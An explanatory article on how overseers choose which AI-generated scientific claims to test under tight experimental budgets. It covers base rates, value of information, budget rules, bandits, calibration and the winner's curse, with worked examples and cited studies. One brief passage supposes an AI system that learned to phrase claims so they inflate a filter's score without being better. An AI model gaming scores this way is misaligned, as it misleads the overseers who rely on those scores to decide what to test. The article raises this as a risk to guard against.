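# Choosing which AI-generated scientific claims to verify when checking is costly

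## Why there are more claims than experiments to test them

Suppose an AI system gives a biology laboratory 1,000 claims, and the laboratory can test 100. A claim here is a statement that a test could show to be true or false, such as "this protein binds that target" or "this drug slows scarring in liver cells". Someone has to choose which 100 to test and decide how to treat the other 900, some of which are probably true.

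Drug companies have faced a version of this choice for decades, because a chemical library holds far more molecules than any company can study closely. AI systems have now brought it to fields where people used to produce hypotheses slowly. The overseer (the person or body that decides which claims to test and which to rely on) can use two kinds of check. Verification is a test, usually an experiment, whose result the overseer trusts more than the AI system's own assertion. A filter is a cheaper and less reliable check, such as a computed score or an expert's quick reading, that discards or ranks claims before verification. Choosing the right 100 claims to test depends on how good the filter is and what the overseer wants the experiments for.

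### Evidence that the shortage is real

Many authors assert that ideas now outpace experiments, but fewer have measured the gap. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that the cost of generating another hypothesis is approaching zero while the cost of physically testing it is not, so without deep changes to institutions, automation will just move the backlog to the laboratory. Cory-Wright makes much the same argument in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, an opinion piece for Imperial College London. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of the whole field, describes the gap between what AI can propose and what scientists can feasibly test as a recurring theme across the sciences.

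*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of the shortage of experiments. The study, a joint project of Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combined about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 working scientists in the United States and Britain. About 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years toward later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, according to Hall's Scientific American article, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

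Checking also takes up some of the time that AI saves. *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that scientists who reported a net saving put it at just under seven hours a week on average. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone with the average saving, a quarter is about an hour and three quarters a week. Much of this checking is desk work, such as reading code or looking up a reference, rather than experiments, but the two overlap in some fields. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that health and life scientists spent the highest share of their saved time on validation, and that checking the model's output in physical fields means doing the experiment.

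These figures need some discounting. The team recruited its scientists through online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented, as Hall points out. The scientists described their past two years from memory, and more than half did not say that their bottleneck had moved downstream. A growing backlog is also not necessarily a loss. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not look at the quality of the untested hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. If he is wrong and most of the backlog is junk, leaving it untested does little harm.

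A second large study supports the same conclusion, though its main figures are projections. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions with the company's Claude models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, gives the projections. If AI did every non-physical part of a research project and research budgets stayed the same, scientific output would rise 15 to 16 times in some computational fields. It would rise three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work. With AI's present abilities and widespread adoption, output would rise by a factor of 2.02 in statistics and 1.41 in chemistry. Nobody has observed gains of this size, and the simulations do not fully count the cost of equipment and materials or the quality of the hypotheses. The gap between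 fields is more believable than any of the multipliers because it follows from how much of the work is physical.

The Anthropic study gives some reason to doubt that AI is producing a flood of claims. Generating ideas and hypotheses made up only 4.2% of scientific sessions in Claude and 2.1% in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Most scientists use these systems to analyse data and to write. But the share of sessions is a poor guide to the number of claims, because one session can produce dozens of hypotheses.

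### Cheap checks in mathematics, slow ones in biology

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay that draws on interviews with the company's own researchers, borrows its terms from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by conjecture and refutation. AI agents, which are language models with a goal and a set of tools, have made conjectures easy to produce, but refutation still needs equipment and institutions and remains slow. One of these agents, Co-Scientist, directs subagents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, and a few of its proposals have since held up in the laboratory.

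Mathematics is the main exception. An AI system can write a proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians care about, but nobody has to search the proof for gaps. Because automated checking takes almost no effort, a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep those that pass. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) credits this method with improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades.

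To test a claim that a certain gene helps human cells resist ageing, a technician has to grow the cells, alter the gene, wait, and measure. More computing power doesn't make the cells divide faster. Each attempt also uses up samples and instrument time, which *Scaling Science* (2026) lists as hard constraints, along with the time that reactions and cultivation take. Zitnik and colleagues describe biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partially informative. A gene that matters in a dish may not matter in an animal, so a passed test may support only a narrower claim than the one the AI system made.

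Robotic laboratories are still of limited help. Google DeepMind, which is investing in them, acknowledges that they suit only some fields, are expensive to build and are at an early stage. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that the experiments people can automate are still mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

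In mathematics, human attention is scarce. Thang Luong, who led work on Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system for generating and checking proofs, warns in the essay of "proof indigestion", with AI producing results faster than people can review them. Somebody competent has to read any solution that exists only in ordinary language. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) proposes a way to reduce that reading by separating the task of proposing errors from the task of validating them. Finding an error means searching the whole solution, while judging one that someone has already pointed out means looking at one spot. This method needs a written argument to inspect, so it wouldn't work for a bare prediction that one protein binds another.

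When testing a claim costs far more than generating it, cheaper generation barely increases the number of claims a laboratory can test. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of discovery through AI, considers a system with a fixed budget that verifies every candidate it generates. The number of candidates it can handle is the budget divided by the combined cost of generating and verifying one. If generating a claim costs $1 and testing it costs $1,000, a laboratory with $100,100 can handle 100 claims. If generation were free, the same budget would cover 100.1 claims.

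Free generation helps a laboratory only if it generates many claims and tests a chosen few. How many it should generate depends on how quickly the chance that a claim is true drops with rank. *NOVA* notes that without a model of this decline, there is no universal rule for dividing the budget. If the ranking is no better than chance, generating 1,000 claims is no more useful than generating 100.

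### How much a passed check proves

Any check, whether filter or experiment, can go wrong in two ways. It can pass a false claim, which is a false positive, or fail a true one, which is a false negative. A true claim that passes is a true positive. Two rates describe the check itself:

- Sensitivity is the share of true claims that pass. Statisticians call the same quantity "power" when the check is a significance test.
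- The false positive rate is the share of false claims that pass. In a significance test it corresponds to the significance level, conventionally 5%.

Neither rate answers the overseer's question, which is how likely a claim is to be true given that it passed. That share is the positive predictive value. It depends on the two rates and also on the base rate, the share of all submitted claims that are true. Write b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate. By Bayes' theorem,

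positive predictive value = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 claims are true, and the filter passes 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. Then 80 true claims and 45 false claims pass, so 64% of the 125 claims that pass are true. In *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, Colquhoun (2014) used the same numbers for a series of candidate drugs to show that 36% of "discoveries" can be false at a 5% significance level.

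If only 10 of the 1,000 claims are true, the same filter passes 8 true claims and 49 or 50 false ones, so about 14% of the claims that pass are true. The percentage is lower because fewer of the original claims were true, not because the filter makes errors at a higher rate.

The table gives the result for several base rates, with the false positive rate held at 5%. Its last column shows a weaker check that catches only 30% of true claims. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* describes power that low as common in published neuroscience.

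| True claims among 1,000 | True claims that pass (80% sensitivity) | False claims that pass | Share of passing claims that are true | Same share at 30% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49.5 | 14% | 6% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% | 40% |
| 400 | 320 | 30 | 91% | 80% |
| 550 | 440 | 22.5 | 95% | 88% |

A low base rate reduces the share of passing claims that are true more than a weak check does. If 40% of claims are true, four in five of those that pass the weaker check, which passes only 30% of true claims, are true. If 1% are true, only about one in seven of those that pass the better check are true.

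The overseer seldom knows the base rate, and even a well-informed guess can be badly off. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, accepted the arithmetic in Colquhoun's example but disputed his assumption that only a tenth of biomedical scientists' hypotheses are correct. If at least 55% are correct, no more than 5% of the positive results are false. Both sides' calculations are right, but they don't establish which base rate holds in a given laboratory. In his reply, *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, Colquhoun (2015) added that a result that is only just significant deserves less trust than the average significant result. For a single experiment with a p-value of 0.047, he puts the chance that there is no real effect at 26% or more, under assumptions he considers reasonable. He also conceded that "false discovery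 rate" may have been the wrong name for his measure, because statisticians who test many hypotheses at once already use the term for the expected share of false claims among those they accept.

The base rate is harder to guess for an AI source, since it can shift with the prompt, the model and the kind of question. It can also fall when someone asks for more claims. Suppose the overseer requests 10,000 claims instead of 1,000, and the extra 9,000 are all false. The filter now passes 80 true claims and 495 false ones, and the share that are true drops from 64% to 14%. Safer questions probably raise the base rate, and Gamble reports that about half of the scientists in the Google and MIT survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. But true answers to safer questions are worth less, so a high pass rate alone is not a strong reason to favor a source.

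Filters are still useful. Suppose for simplicity that the laboratory's own experiment never errs. If the overseer picks 100 claims at random from the original 1,000, 100 of which are true, the laboratory will confirm about 10. If the overseer picks the 100 from the 125 that passed the filter, the laboratory will confirm about 64. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims are true, testing every claim that passed takes 57 or 58 experiments and confirms 8, while testing 100 claims picked at random would confirm one. But the filter also rejects some true claims, 20 of them when 100 are true, and nobody will learn of these unless the laboratory also tests some rejected claims.

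### What the overseer wants from a test

So far the aim has been to confirm as many true claims as possible. Experiments can have other aims, and the best 100 claims to test depend on the aim.

Often the overseer wants a usable result. A company looking for a drug needs a molecule that works, and failed candidates matter only because of the money and time spent on them. The overseer should then test claims that are likely to be true and would be valuable if true.

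An overseer who plans to publish a whole list of accepted claims, or to build further research on it, wants assurance that few of them are false. Of the 125 claims that passed the filter, 45 are false. Testing 100 of the 125 at random and removing those that fail leaves 89 claims, of which about 9 are false, so the share of errors falls from 36% to about 10%. The overseer can do better by first testing the claims least likely to be true. A claim with a 50% chance of being true is ten times as likely to be an error that a test would remove as a claim with a 95% chance. Someone looking for a drug would instead test the 95% claim first, if both were equally valuable.

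The overseer may instead want to know how reliable the source is, to decide how to treat its next 10,000 claims. The laboratory should then run a random audit, which tests claims drawn at random from everything the AI system submitted. If 10 of 100 randomly drawn claims prove true, the base rate is about 10%, give or take six percentage points. An audit is a poor way to find usable results, since 90 of the 100 experiments yield none, but those failures are as informative about the base rate as the successes.

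Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012) formalize part of this distinction in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*. They treat finding as many members of a class as possible ("active search") and estimating what proportion belongs to it ("active surveying") as separate problems, each with its own measure of success, and derive the best policy for each. They also prove that in active search, a policy that looks further ahead can beat a more short-sighted one by an arbitrarily large margin. A claim with a middling chance of being true may therefore be better to test than a likelier one, if its result would show which of fifty related claims to test next.

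One set of experiments can serve several purposes to some degree, but those purposes compete for the same 100 experiments, and a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the laboratory chose which claims to test. If it tests 100 claims that passed the filter and 64 hold up, it has 64 results to work with. But if 10% of all the AI system's claims are true, someone who takes 64% as the system's accuracy overestimates it more than sixfold.

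## What one more test is worth

A test is worth running only if its result could change what the overseer does. Suppose an AI system claims that a compound slows scarring in liver cells, and the overseer has to decide whether to build a drug program around it. If the overseer would go ahead whatever the test showed, the test can't improve that decision. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from seeing a test result before deciding.

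For a single claim, let p be the probability that it is true, G the gain from acting on it if it is true, and L the loss from acting on it if it is false. Acting without a test gains pG − (1 − p)L on average, while not acting gains and loses nothing, so without a test the overseer should act only if p is above L/(G + L).

Now add a perfect test, one that never errs. The overseer acts only if the claim proves true, which brings pG on average. An overseer who would have left the claim alone is better off by the whole of pG. One who would have acted anyway is better off by (1 − p)L, the loss that the test prevents. Leaving the claim alone is the better default when pG is the smaller of these amounts, and acting is the better default when (1 − p)L is. In both cases, then,

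value of a perfect test = the smaller of pG and (1 − p)L

before subtracting what the test costs. The value peaks at p = L/(G + L), where the overseer has no reason to prefer acting to leaving the claim alone. With G = 10 and L = 30, in whatever unit the overseer likes, the peak is at 75%.

| Probability that the claim is true | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test | Value of a test that passes 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones |
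|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Leave it alone | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | Leave it alone | 5 | 3.25 |
| 75% | Either | 7.5 | 5.63 |
| 95% | Act on it | 1.5 | 0 |

Testing the most likely or the least likely claim probably won't change what the overseer does, so neither is the most worth testing. The overseer was already going to ignore the 10% claim, which will probably fail, and act on the 95% claim, which will probably pass.

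The last column of the table shows what happens when the test can err. An overseer who acts only after a pass can expect psG − (1 − p)fL, where s is the test's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. The test is worth the amount by which this exceeds the expected value of the best choice without a test, or nothing if it doesn't exceed it. For the 10% claim, a pass raises the probability to 64%, still short of the 75% needed to act. For the 95% claim, a failure lowers the probability to 80%, so the overseer should still act. This test is worth something only for claims with an initial probability between about 16% and 93%.

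### Likely, important and worth testing

Choosing the claims most likely to succeed, or the most important ones, does not reliably select the tests with the highest value of information. G and L reflect a claim's importance in the formula, but a very important claim can be so well supported that a test adds little. With G = 1,000, L = 3,000 and p = 99.9%, a perfect test is worth 3, less than half as much as testing the 75% claim in the table.

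The value of a test also differs from the amount of information it yields. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that a rare event with grave consequences may deserve an experiment even if the expected gain in information is modest. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a widely used drug interacts dangerously with another, and that a warning would be worth 1,000 if the danger is real and −30 if it is not. A perfect test of this claim yields 0.14 bits of information on average, compared with one bit for a 50% claim. But testing the drug interaction is worth 20, four times as much as testing the 50% claim in the table.

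### Spending a fixed budget

When tests differ in price, the usual rule is to divide each test's value by its cost and work down the list from the highest ratio until the money runs out. This rule can fail because a laboratory can't buy part of a test. Suppose the laboratory has $10,000, a perfect test of the 75% claim costs $6,000, and perfect tests of two separate 50% claims cost $5,000 each. The 75% claim has the best ratio, but testing it leaves too little money for either of the others, so the laboratory gets a value of 7.5. Testing the two 50% claims would have given 10. The problem almost disappears with hundreds of small tests, because the loss from following the rule is never more than the value of the first test that doesn't fit the budget.

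The list should contain pairs of claims and tests, because there may be several ways to test the same claim. *Scaling Science* recommends choosing the evaluation method together with the candidate instead of putting every candidate through the same sequence of screens. If the fallible test in the table costs $1,000 and the perfect test costs $5,000, the fallible test is the better buy for a 50% claim, since it provides a value of 3.25 per thousand dollars, compared with 1 for the perfect test. For the 10% claim, the fallible test is a waste of $1,000. *Scaling Science* also cites research in which cheap, unreliable measurements raised the total cost of finding a good candidate.

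A test also uses time and money that could have gone to something else. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore defines the value of a diagnostic step as the value of the best plan that begins with it minus the value of the best plan that doesn't. This value can be negative. An overseer who subtracts costs this way should not count the same dollar twice, once against the budget limit and again as a deduction from the benefit.

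How much another test adds depends on how quickly the ranking deteriorates, which *NOVA* leaves open. *Epistemic Throughput* (Lei You, 2026) gives one answer for the case where someone screens K records with little effort and carefully verifies the best B of them. Let b be the share of all records that are worth verifying, and J the information, in bits, that a screening score gives about whether a record is one of them. The share of verified records that were worth verifying is then at most about b + 0.59√(JK/B). If b is 10% and J is a hundredth of a bit, screening 1,000 records to choose 100 could raise that share from 10% to about 29%. The next test would have only about a 19% chance of being worthwhile, because it goes to a record further down the ranking. These figures are upper limits, which the paper shows can be reached when the screen is weak. If the scores follow a bell curve and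 tests are very scarce, screening more records helps much less.

### Claims that rest on other claims

Ranking tests one by one also goes wrong when claims depend on each other. Suppose an AI system claims that a gene drives scarring and that each of ten drugs that block the gene will slow the scarring. The gene claim has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each drug has a 90% chance of working; if it is false, none of them works. Each drug claim is therefore 45% likely. For each drug, G is still 10 and L is still 30, and every experiment is perfect and costs 4.

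Testing all ten drugs costs 40. On average 4.5 of them work, and each working drug is worth 10, so the experiments are worth 45 and the overseer gains 5 after costs. Testing only the gene claim costs 4. The gene claim proves true half the time. When it does, the probability of each drug claim rises to 90%, and acting on all ten without further tests brings an average of 6 per drug, or 60 in total. That one experiment is therefore worth 30 on average, and the overseer gains 26 after costs.

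The comparison slightly undervalues testing a drug. A laboratory that tests one drug and sees it work also learns that the gene matters, and can then act on the other nine. With that benefit included, the first drug test is worth 28.8, nearly as much as the gene test. The gene test has a clear advantage only if it is cheaper than a drug test, or if a drug could work for an unrelated reason, which would make its success weak evidence about the gene.

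An overseer can only look for such claims if somebody has written down what depends on what. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) proposes a map of a research program that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. Each critical claim has a named reviewer and a point by which someone must verify it. Researchers who rely on the claim past that point while it is still unverified take on "verification debt". *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a similar graph for research on the inner workings of neural networks, in which a new verdict on one claim changes the scores of the claims that rest on it. No such graph can be complete, since reasons rest on further reasons, but it only has to include the assumptions that could change a decision.

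### An economic model of predicting, then testing

*Superhuman Science*, by the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022), treats innovation as a two-stage search. A prediction model ranks candidates, such as molecules, by their chance of success, and the innovator then pays to test those at the top of the ranking.

Their advice to test the most likely candidate first is consistent with the formula above because they assume that regulators require a test before anything goes on sale, as with a new medicine. In that case nobody can act on an untested claim, so a test can't prevent a mistake that someone would otherwise make. Its value is pG, which is largest for the most likely claim. Claims of middling probability are the best ones to test only where people would otherwise act on some claims without testing them. A research group deciding which AI-generated findings to build on can do that,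 and probably often does.

The number of candidates to test depends on whether one success is enough. Suppose the top five candidates' chances of success are 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a success is worth $1 million, and a test costs $100,000.

- If every success brings its own $1 million, the innovator should test all five, since even the last is worth its cost.
- If one success is enough and all tests have to start together, the innovator should test only two. The third would matter only if the first two failed and it succeeded, which has a 9% chance and is therefore worth $90,000.
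- If one success is enough and the innovator can test one candidate at a time, it pays to go as far as the fifth and stop at the first success. That takes 2.2 tests on average, and the expected profit is about $631,000, compared with $500,000 for testing two at once.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, develop the one-at-a-time version and account for delay. Testing one by one is better suited to fast tests. Tests in much of biology are slow, and if each takes a year, running several at once can be better even though some will prove unnecessary.

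A better AI system can therefore either raise or lower the demand for experiments. If every success has its own value, a better ranking usually lifts more candidates above the 10% line, so the laboratory has more to test. If one success is enough and the tests start together, raising the top candidate from 50% to 90% cuts the value of the second test to $40,000, so the innovator should run only one test.

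The 2022 paper also covers cheap, fallible screens. Suppose again that every success has its own value, and that a $10,000 screen misses 20% of good candidates and passes 5% of bad ones. Candidates with a chance of success between about 2% and 31% should then go through the screen first, and stronger ones should go straight to the full test. Without the screen, candidates below 10% would not be worth testing.

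When candidates differ in payoff, the model ranks them by payoff minus the ratio of cost to probability of success, a rule from the economist Martin Weitzman. Suppose one candidate has a 50% chance of a payoff of 10, another has a 10% chance of 50, and each costs 1 to test. Both have an expected payoff of 5, but the rule scores them 8 and 40, so the long shot should go first. If it succeeds, the innovator can stop. If the safer candidate went first, the long shot would be worth testing even after a success, so the innovator would always pay for both tests.

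*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), a later book chapter by the same economists, treats scientific productivity as four stages multiplied together, from generating questions to testing. In this model, doubling the number of tests a scientist can run has the same effect as doubling the chance that each test succeeds.

The basic model assumes the predicted probabilities are correct and leaves out the value of using test results to improve the prediction model. Agrawal and his co-authors say that results for candidates close to the cutoff may improve later choices most, and that testing in regions with little data can make sense if tests are cheap. They expect companies to run too few tests in those regions, because the company pays for the test while much of the benefit goes to others.

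### Testing in order to learn

Statisticians study this trade-off as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and must divide a limited number of pulls between the machine that looks best so far and others that might be better. Suppose a laboratory has 100 tests and two families of claims. About 30% of claims in the first family hold up. The second family is new, with a 40% chance that half of its claims hold up and a 60% chance that only 5% do, which makes 23% on average. If the laboratory ranked claims by probability, it would use all 100 tests on the first family and expect about 30 successes. If it instead used ten tests on the new family and the other 90 on whichever family the results favored, it could expect about 36. This assumes that ten results are enough to tell whether the new family's success rate is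 50% or 5%, which they usually are.

Many bandit methods score each option by its estimated success rate plus a bonus that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. Untested options therefore get some tests early, and the bonus shrinks as results come in. These methods are designed to maximize total successes during testing. Best-candidate identification suits cases where only the final choice matters, so more tests can go to separating the leading candidates. A related approach looks for every candidate above a set standard. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (2026) applies this approach to checks with different costs, choosing at each step which candidate to check and on which attribute. It compares the method with an even split of the budget and with a version that ignores costs.

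Agrawal and colleagues point out that the standard bandit problem is a poor fit for many scientific searches. A search for one working drug stops at the first success, and a result for one molecule provides evidence about similar molecules. They suggest contextual bandits, which use the features of each option to predict its payoff, but expect that using them in practice would require rules of thumb.

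All these methods depend on the hypotheses somebody has thought of. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) shows how badly a search can go when the truth isn't among them. Cang asked two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, to find an equation linking an output to three inputs. The output followed a smooth curve except for a narrow, high peak that covered 7% of the range of one input. All four starting measurements missed it. In each of 12 rounds, the AI model could propose up to three equations and choose two new conditions to measure.

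Measuring where the leading hypotheses disagree most, a common strategy in experimental design, led away from the peak here. Every leading equation was a smooth curve, and smooth curves fitted to the same data agreed across the gap where the peak lay. Sonnet 5.5 measured in the peak region in 19 of 32 trials. GPT-6.1-Sol, which followed the strategy more closely, did so in only 1 of 32, and the disagreements it targeted were typically smaller than the noise in a single measurement. Random choices would have reached the region in 82% of trials, and a simple rule of always measuring the middle of the widest gap reached it in all 32.

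Sonnet 5.5 reliably found the right equation only when it measured at least three positions in the peak region. Cang ran 32 more trials with the model, bringing the total to 64, and in 32 of the 64 the model took at least one measurement in that region. It found the equation in all ten trials where it measured three or more positions there, in one of five where it measured two, and in none of 17 where it measured only one. When the first strong signal came in the last three rounds, too little of the budget remained to follow it up. Cang recommends spreading early experiments across wide gaps and then concentrating on anomalies.

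This was a small simulated problem, and the AI models couldn't run code. The gap-splitting rule also relied on advance knowledge of which input held the peak. With 20 inputs, dividing each range into just ten parts gives 10²⁰ combinations, too many for any laboratory to cover. But an overseer's value-of-information calculation could fail for the same reason the models did. If every hypothesis on the list predicts the same result for an experiment, its calculated value is zero, even though it may be the one that turns up something new. An overseer therefore has to use judgment to set aside some tests for unexplored regions, and Cang's results don't show how many.

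### If the numbers are guesses

Nobody knows p, G or L for certain, though some costs are easier to estimate than others. *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026) notes that a false positive wastes an experimental slot costing thousands of dollars, while the cost of missing a true candidate is hard to quantify. How much this uncertainty matters depends on whether a wrong estimate would change the choice of test. The table keeps G at 10, varies L, and gives the value of a perfect test for each of the four claims.

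| Loss from acting on a false claim | 10% claim | 50% claim | 75% claim | 95% claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 5 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 1 | 5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 1 | 5 | 7.5 | 3 |
| 300 | 1 | 5 | 7.5 | 9.5 |

Doubling the loss from 30 to 60 doesn't change which claim to test first. Halving it moves the 50% claim to the top, but an overseer who still tested the 75% claim would get 3.75 instead of 5. The 95% claim comes first only if the loss is above 150, five times the original guess, and the 10% claim only if it is below 2, a fifteenth of that guess. As long as all the claims share the same stakes, only the ratio of G to L affects the order, so doubling G has the same effect as halving L.

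That ratio is easier to estimate than either number. Overseers can ask themselves how sure they would need to be to act without a test. Someone who answers 75% is treating the loss as three times the gain, even if they have never estimated either.

The method is more sensitive to errors when claims differ in importance. For a claim that the overseer would otherwise leave alone, the value of a test is pG, so a tenfold error in the gain G produces a tenfold error in the test's value. Estimates of a discovery's worth can easily be that far off. In such cases it is probably better to sort claims into a few broad classes of importance and use the formula only within each class.

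Errors in p do the most harm when p is high. With G = 10 and L = 30, each percentage point of p adds 0.1 to the value of a perfect test below 75% and subtracts 0.3 above it. If an AI system reports 95% confidence in a claim whose real chance of being true is 75%, the overseer will value a perfect test at 1.5 instead of 7.5, and will probably act on the claim without testing it.

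## Scores, AI reviewers and expert judgement as cheap filters

An AI system that assigns 95% confidence to claims with a 75% chance of being true may still rank claims in the right order. Discrimination is the ability to rank true claims above false ones. A filter is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match outcomes, so that about 70% of the claims it scores at 70% are true. An overseer who only has to pick 100 claims to test needs discrimination. Calibration also matters if the overseer will act on some claims without testing them, or wants to calculate what a test is worth.

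Good calibration in a filter does not guarantee good ranking, or vice versa. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are true. A filter that gives every claim a 10% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated, but it offers no reason to test one claim rather than another. A filter that gives every true claim 99% and every false one 98% ranks perfectly, so its top 100 claims are all true. But an overseer who trusted its probabilities and acted on every claim above 75% would act on all 900 false claims.

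Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. With a calibration set, a collection of claims with known outcomes, the overseer can look up how often claims with a given score proved true and use that share instead of the score. In the example, 98% would be replaced by 0%. Replacing scores can't help a filter that gives every claim the same score. The repair also works only while new claims resemble the old ones. The same condition matters equally for conformal selection, a statistical method for choosing claims with a guaranteed error rate.

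### Scoring a filter at a fixed budget

A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. It covers the whole ranking, though a laboratory with 100 tests only cares about the top. *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* proposes a measure for a fixed number of tests:

score = share of all true candidates selected − λ × share of selected candidates that are false − γ × share of candidates left undecided

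The weights λ and γ set the penalties for false selections and for abstaining. In the paper's example, 10 of 100 candidates are true, λ is 1 and γ is 0.3. A selector that picks eight true candidates and two false ones scores 0.6. One that picks five true and five false candidates scores 0. One that picks five true candidates and no false ones, but abstains on 50 others, scores 0.35.

The paper then compares 39 selectors on 41,127 compounds already screened for activity against HIV, of which 3.5% were active. A random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees, did best. When it could select 5% of the compounds, it found 839 of the 1,443 active ones, and 41% of its selections were active. Seven language models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, were given only a line of text describing each compound's structure. Averaged over six budgets, they scored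 between −0.59 and −0.86, compared with −0.82 for random choice and −0.05 for the forest. Language models that were given the forest's predictions and could revise them scored −0.13 at best, so their revisions made the ranking worse.

The forest had a large advantage because it was trained on about 33,000 results from the same screen. The language models had at most six examples, no tools, and 200 compounds to judge per request. A laboratory that already has thousands of results from one assay should probably train a simple model on them before it tries a language model, but people overseeing new kinds of claims rarely have such data.

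Under the default penalties, a selector that rejects every compound scores 0, higher than the forest, because it makes no false selections and leaves nothing undecided. A λ of 1 is evidently too harsh for drug screening. The paper's own cost estimates for that use give 0.1, which would put the forest at about 0.52 for the 5% budget. The selectors' ranking changed only moderately across 63 combinations of penalties, so it is more reliable than the scores themselves.

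### Why top-scoring claims look better than they are

Many scores estimate a quantity, such as how much a drug reduces scarring, rather than a probability. If each score is the claim's true value plus a random error, the top-ranked claims probably rank so high partly because errors raised their scores. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

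If true values and errors both follow bell curves and are independent of each other, the overseer can correct for the luck by shrinking each score toward the average:

expected true value = average + (score − average) × true variance / (true variance + error variance)

If 1,000 claims have an average of 0 and both variances are 1, the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, so the top score should be near 4.6. Because the variances are equal, the formula halves this score, giving the claim an expected true value of about 2.3, still far better than the 0 expected from a claim picked at random.

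The exaggeration grows with the number of claims. With a million claims, the top score would be near 6.9 and the top-scoring claim's expected true value about 3.4. Going from 1,000 claims to a million raises the top score by 2.3 but that expected true value by only 1.1.

Shrinking every score by the same fraction doesn't change the ranking, but the ranking can change when some scores are less reliable and so shrink more. For example, a claim with a score of 3 and an error variance of 1 has an expected true value of 1.5, while one with a score of 2.4 and an error variance of 0.25 has an expected true value of 1.9. The second claim is therefore the better one to test.

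The formula fails if someone has optimized the generator against the same score. Suppose an AI system has learned in training to phrase its claims in a way that adds 3 points to every score without improving the claims. A score of 4.6 then corresponds to an expected true value of 0.8, but an overseer using the old formula would expect 2.3. Protein designers run this risk when they search for sequences that a structure-prediction model rates highly. The overseer can refit the formula to new test results, or keep one filter out of the generator's training and use it only for selection.

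### Expert ratings before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured how well experts can judge research ideas before anyone has tried them. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, produced 24 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, and researchers wrote another 19. Each of 43 researchers then carried out one randomly assigned idea, spending 103 hours on average. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from rated the finished projects.

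| Average rating, from 1 to 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

After execution, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones on all four measures. The human ideas then scored higher, but the difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. The study is therefore good evidence that experts had overrated the AI ideas, and weaker evidence that those ideas were worse than the human ones.

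The winner's curse may explain part of the fall. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that the agent generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic and ranked them in a tournament. If tournament rankings and expert ratings are both too high for ambitious proposals, the agent will have selected ideas that experts overrate. Luck in the tournament alone would not have inflated the experts' ratings, because the experts judged the ideas afresh. Si and colleagues also found that reviewers who saw only the ideas often assumed the method would work and rarely noticed weaknesses in the experimental design that were obvious later.

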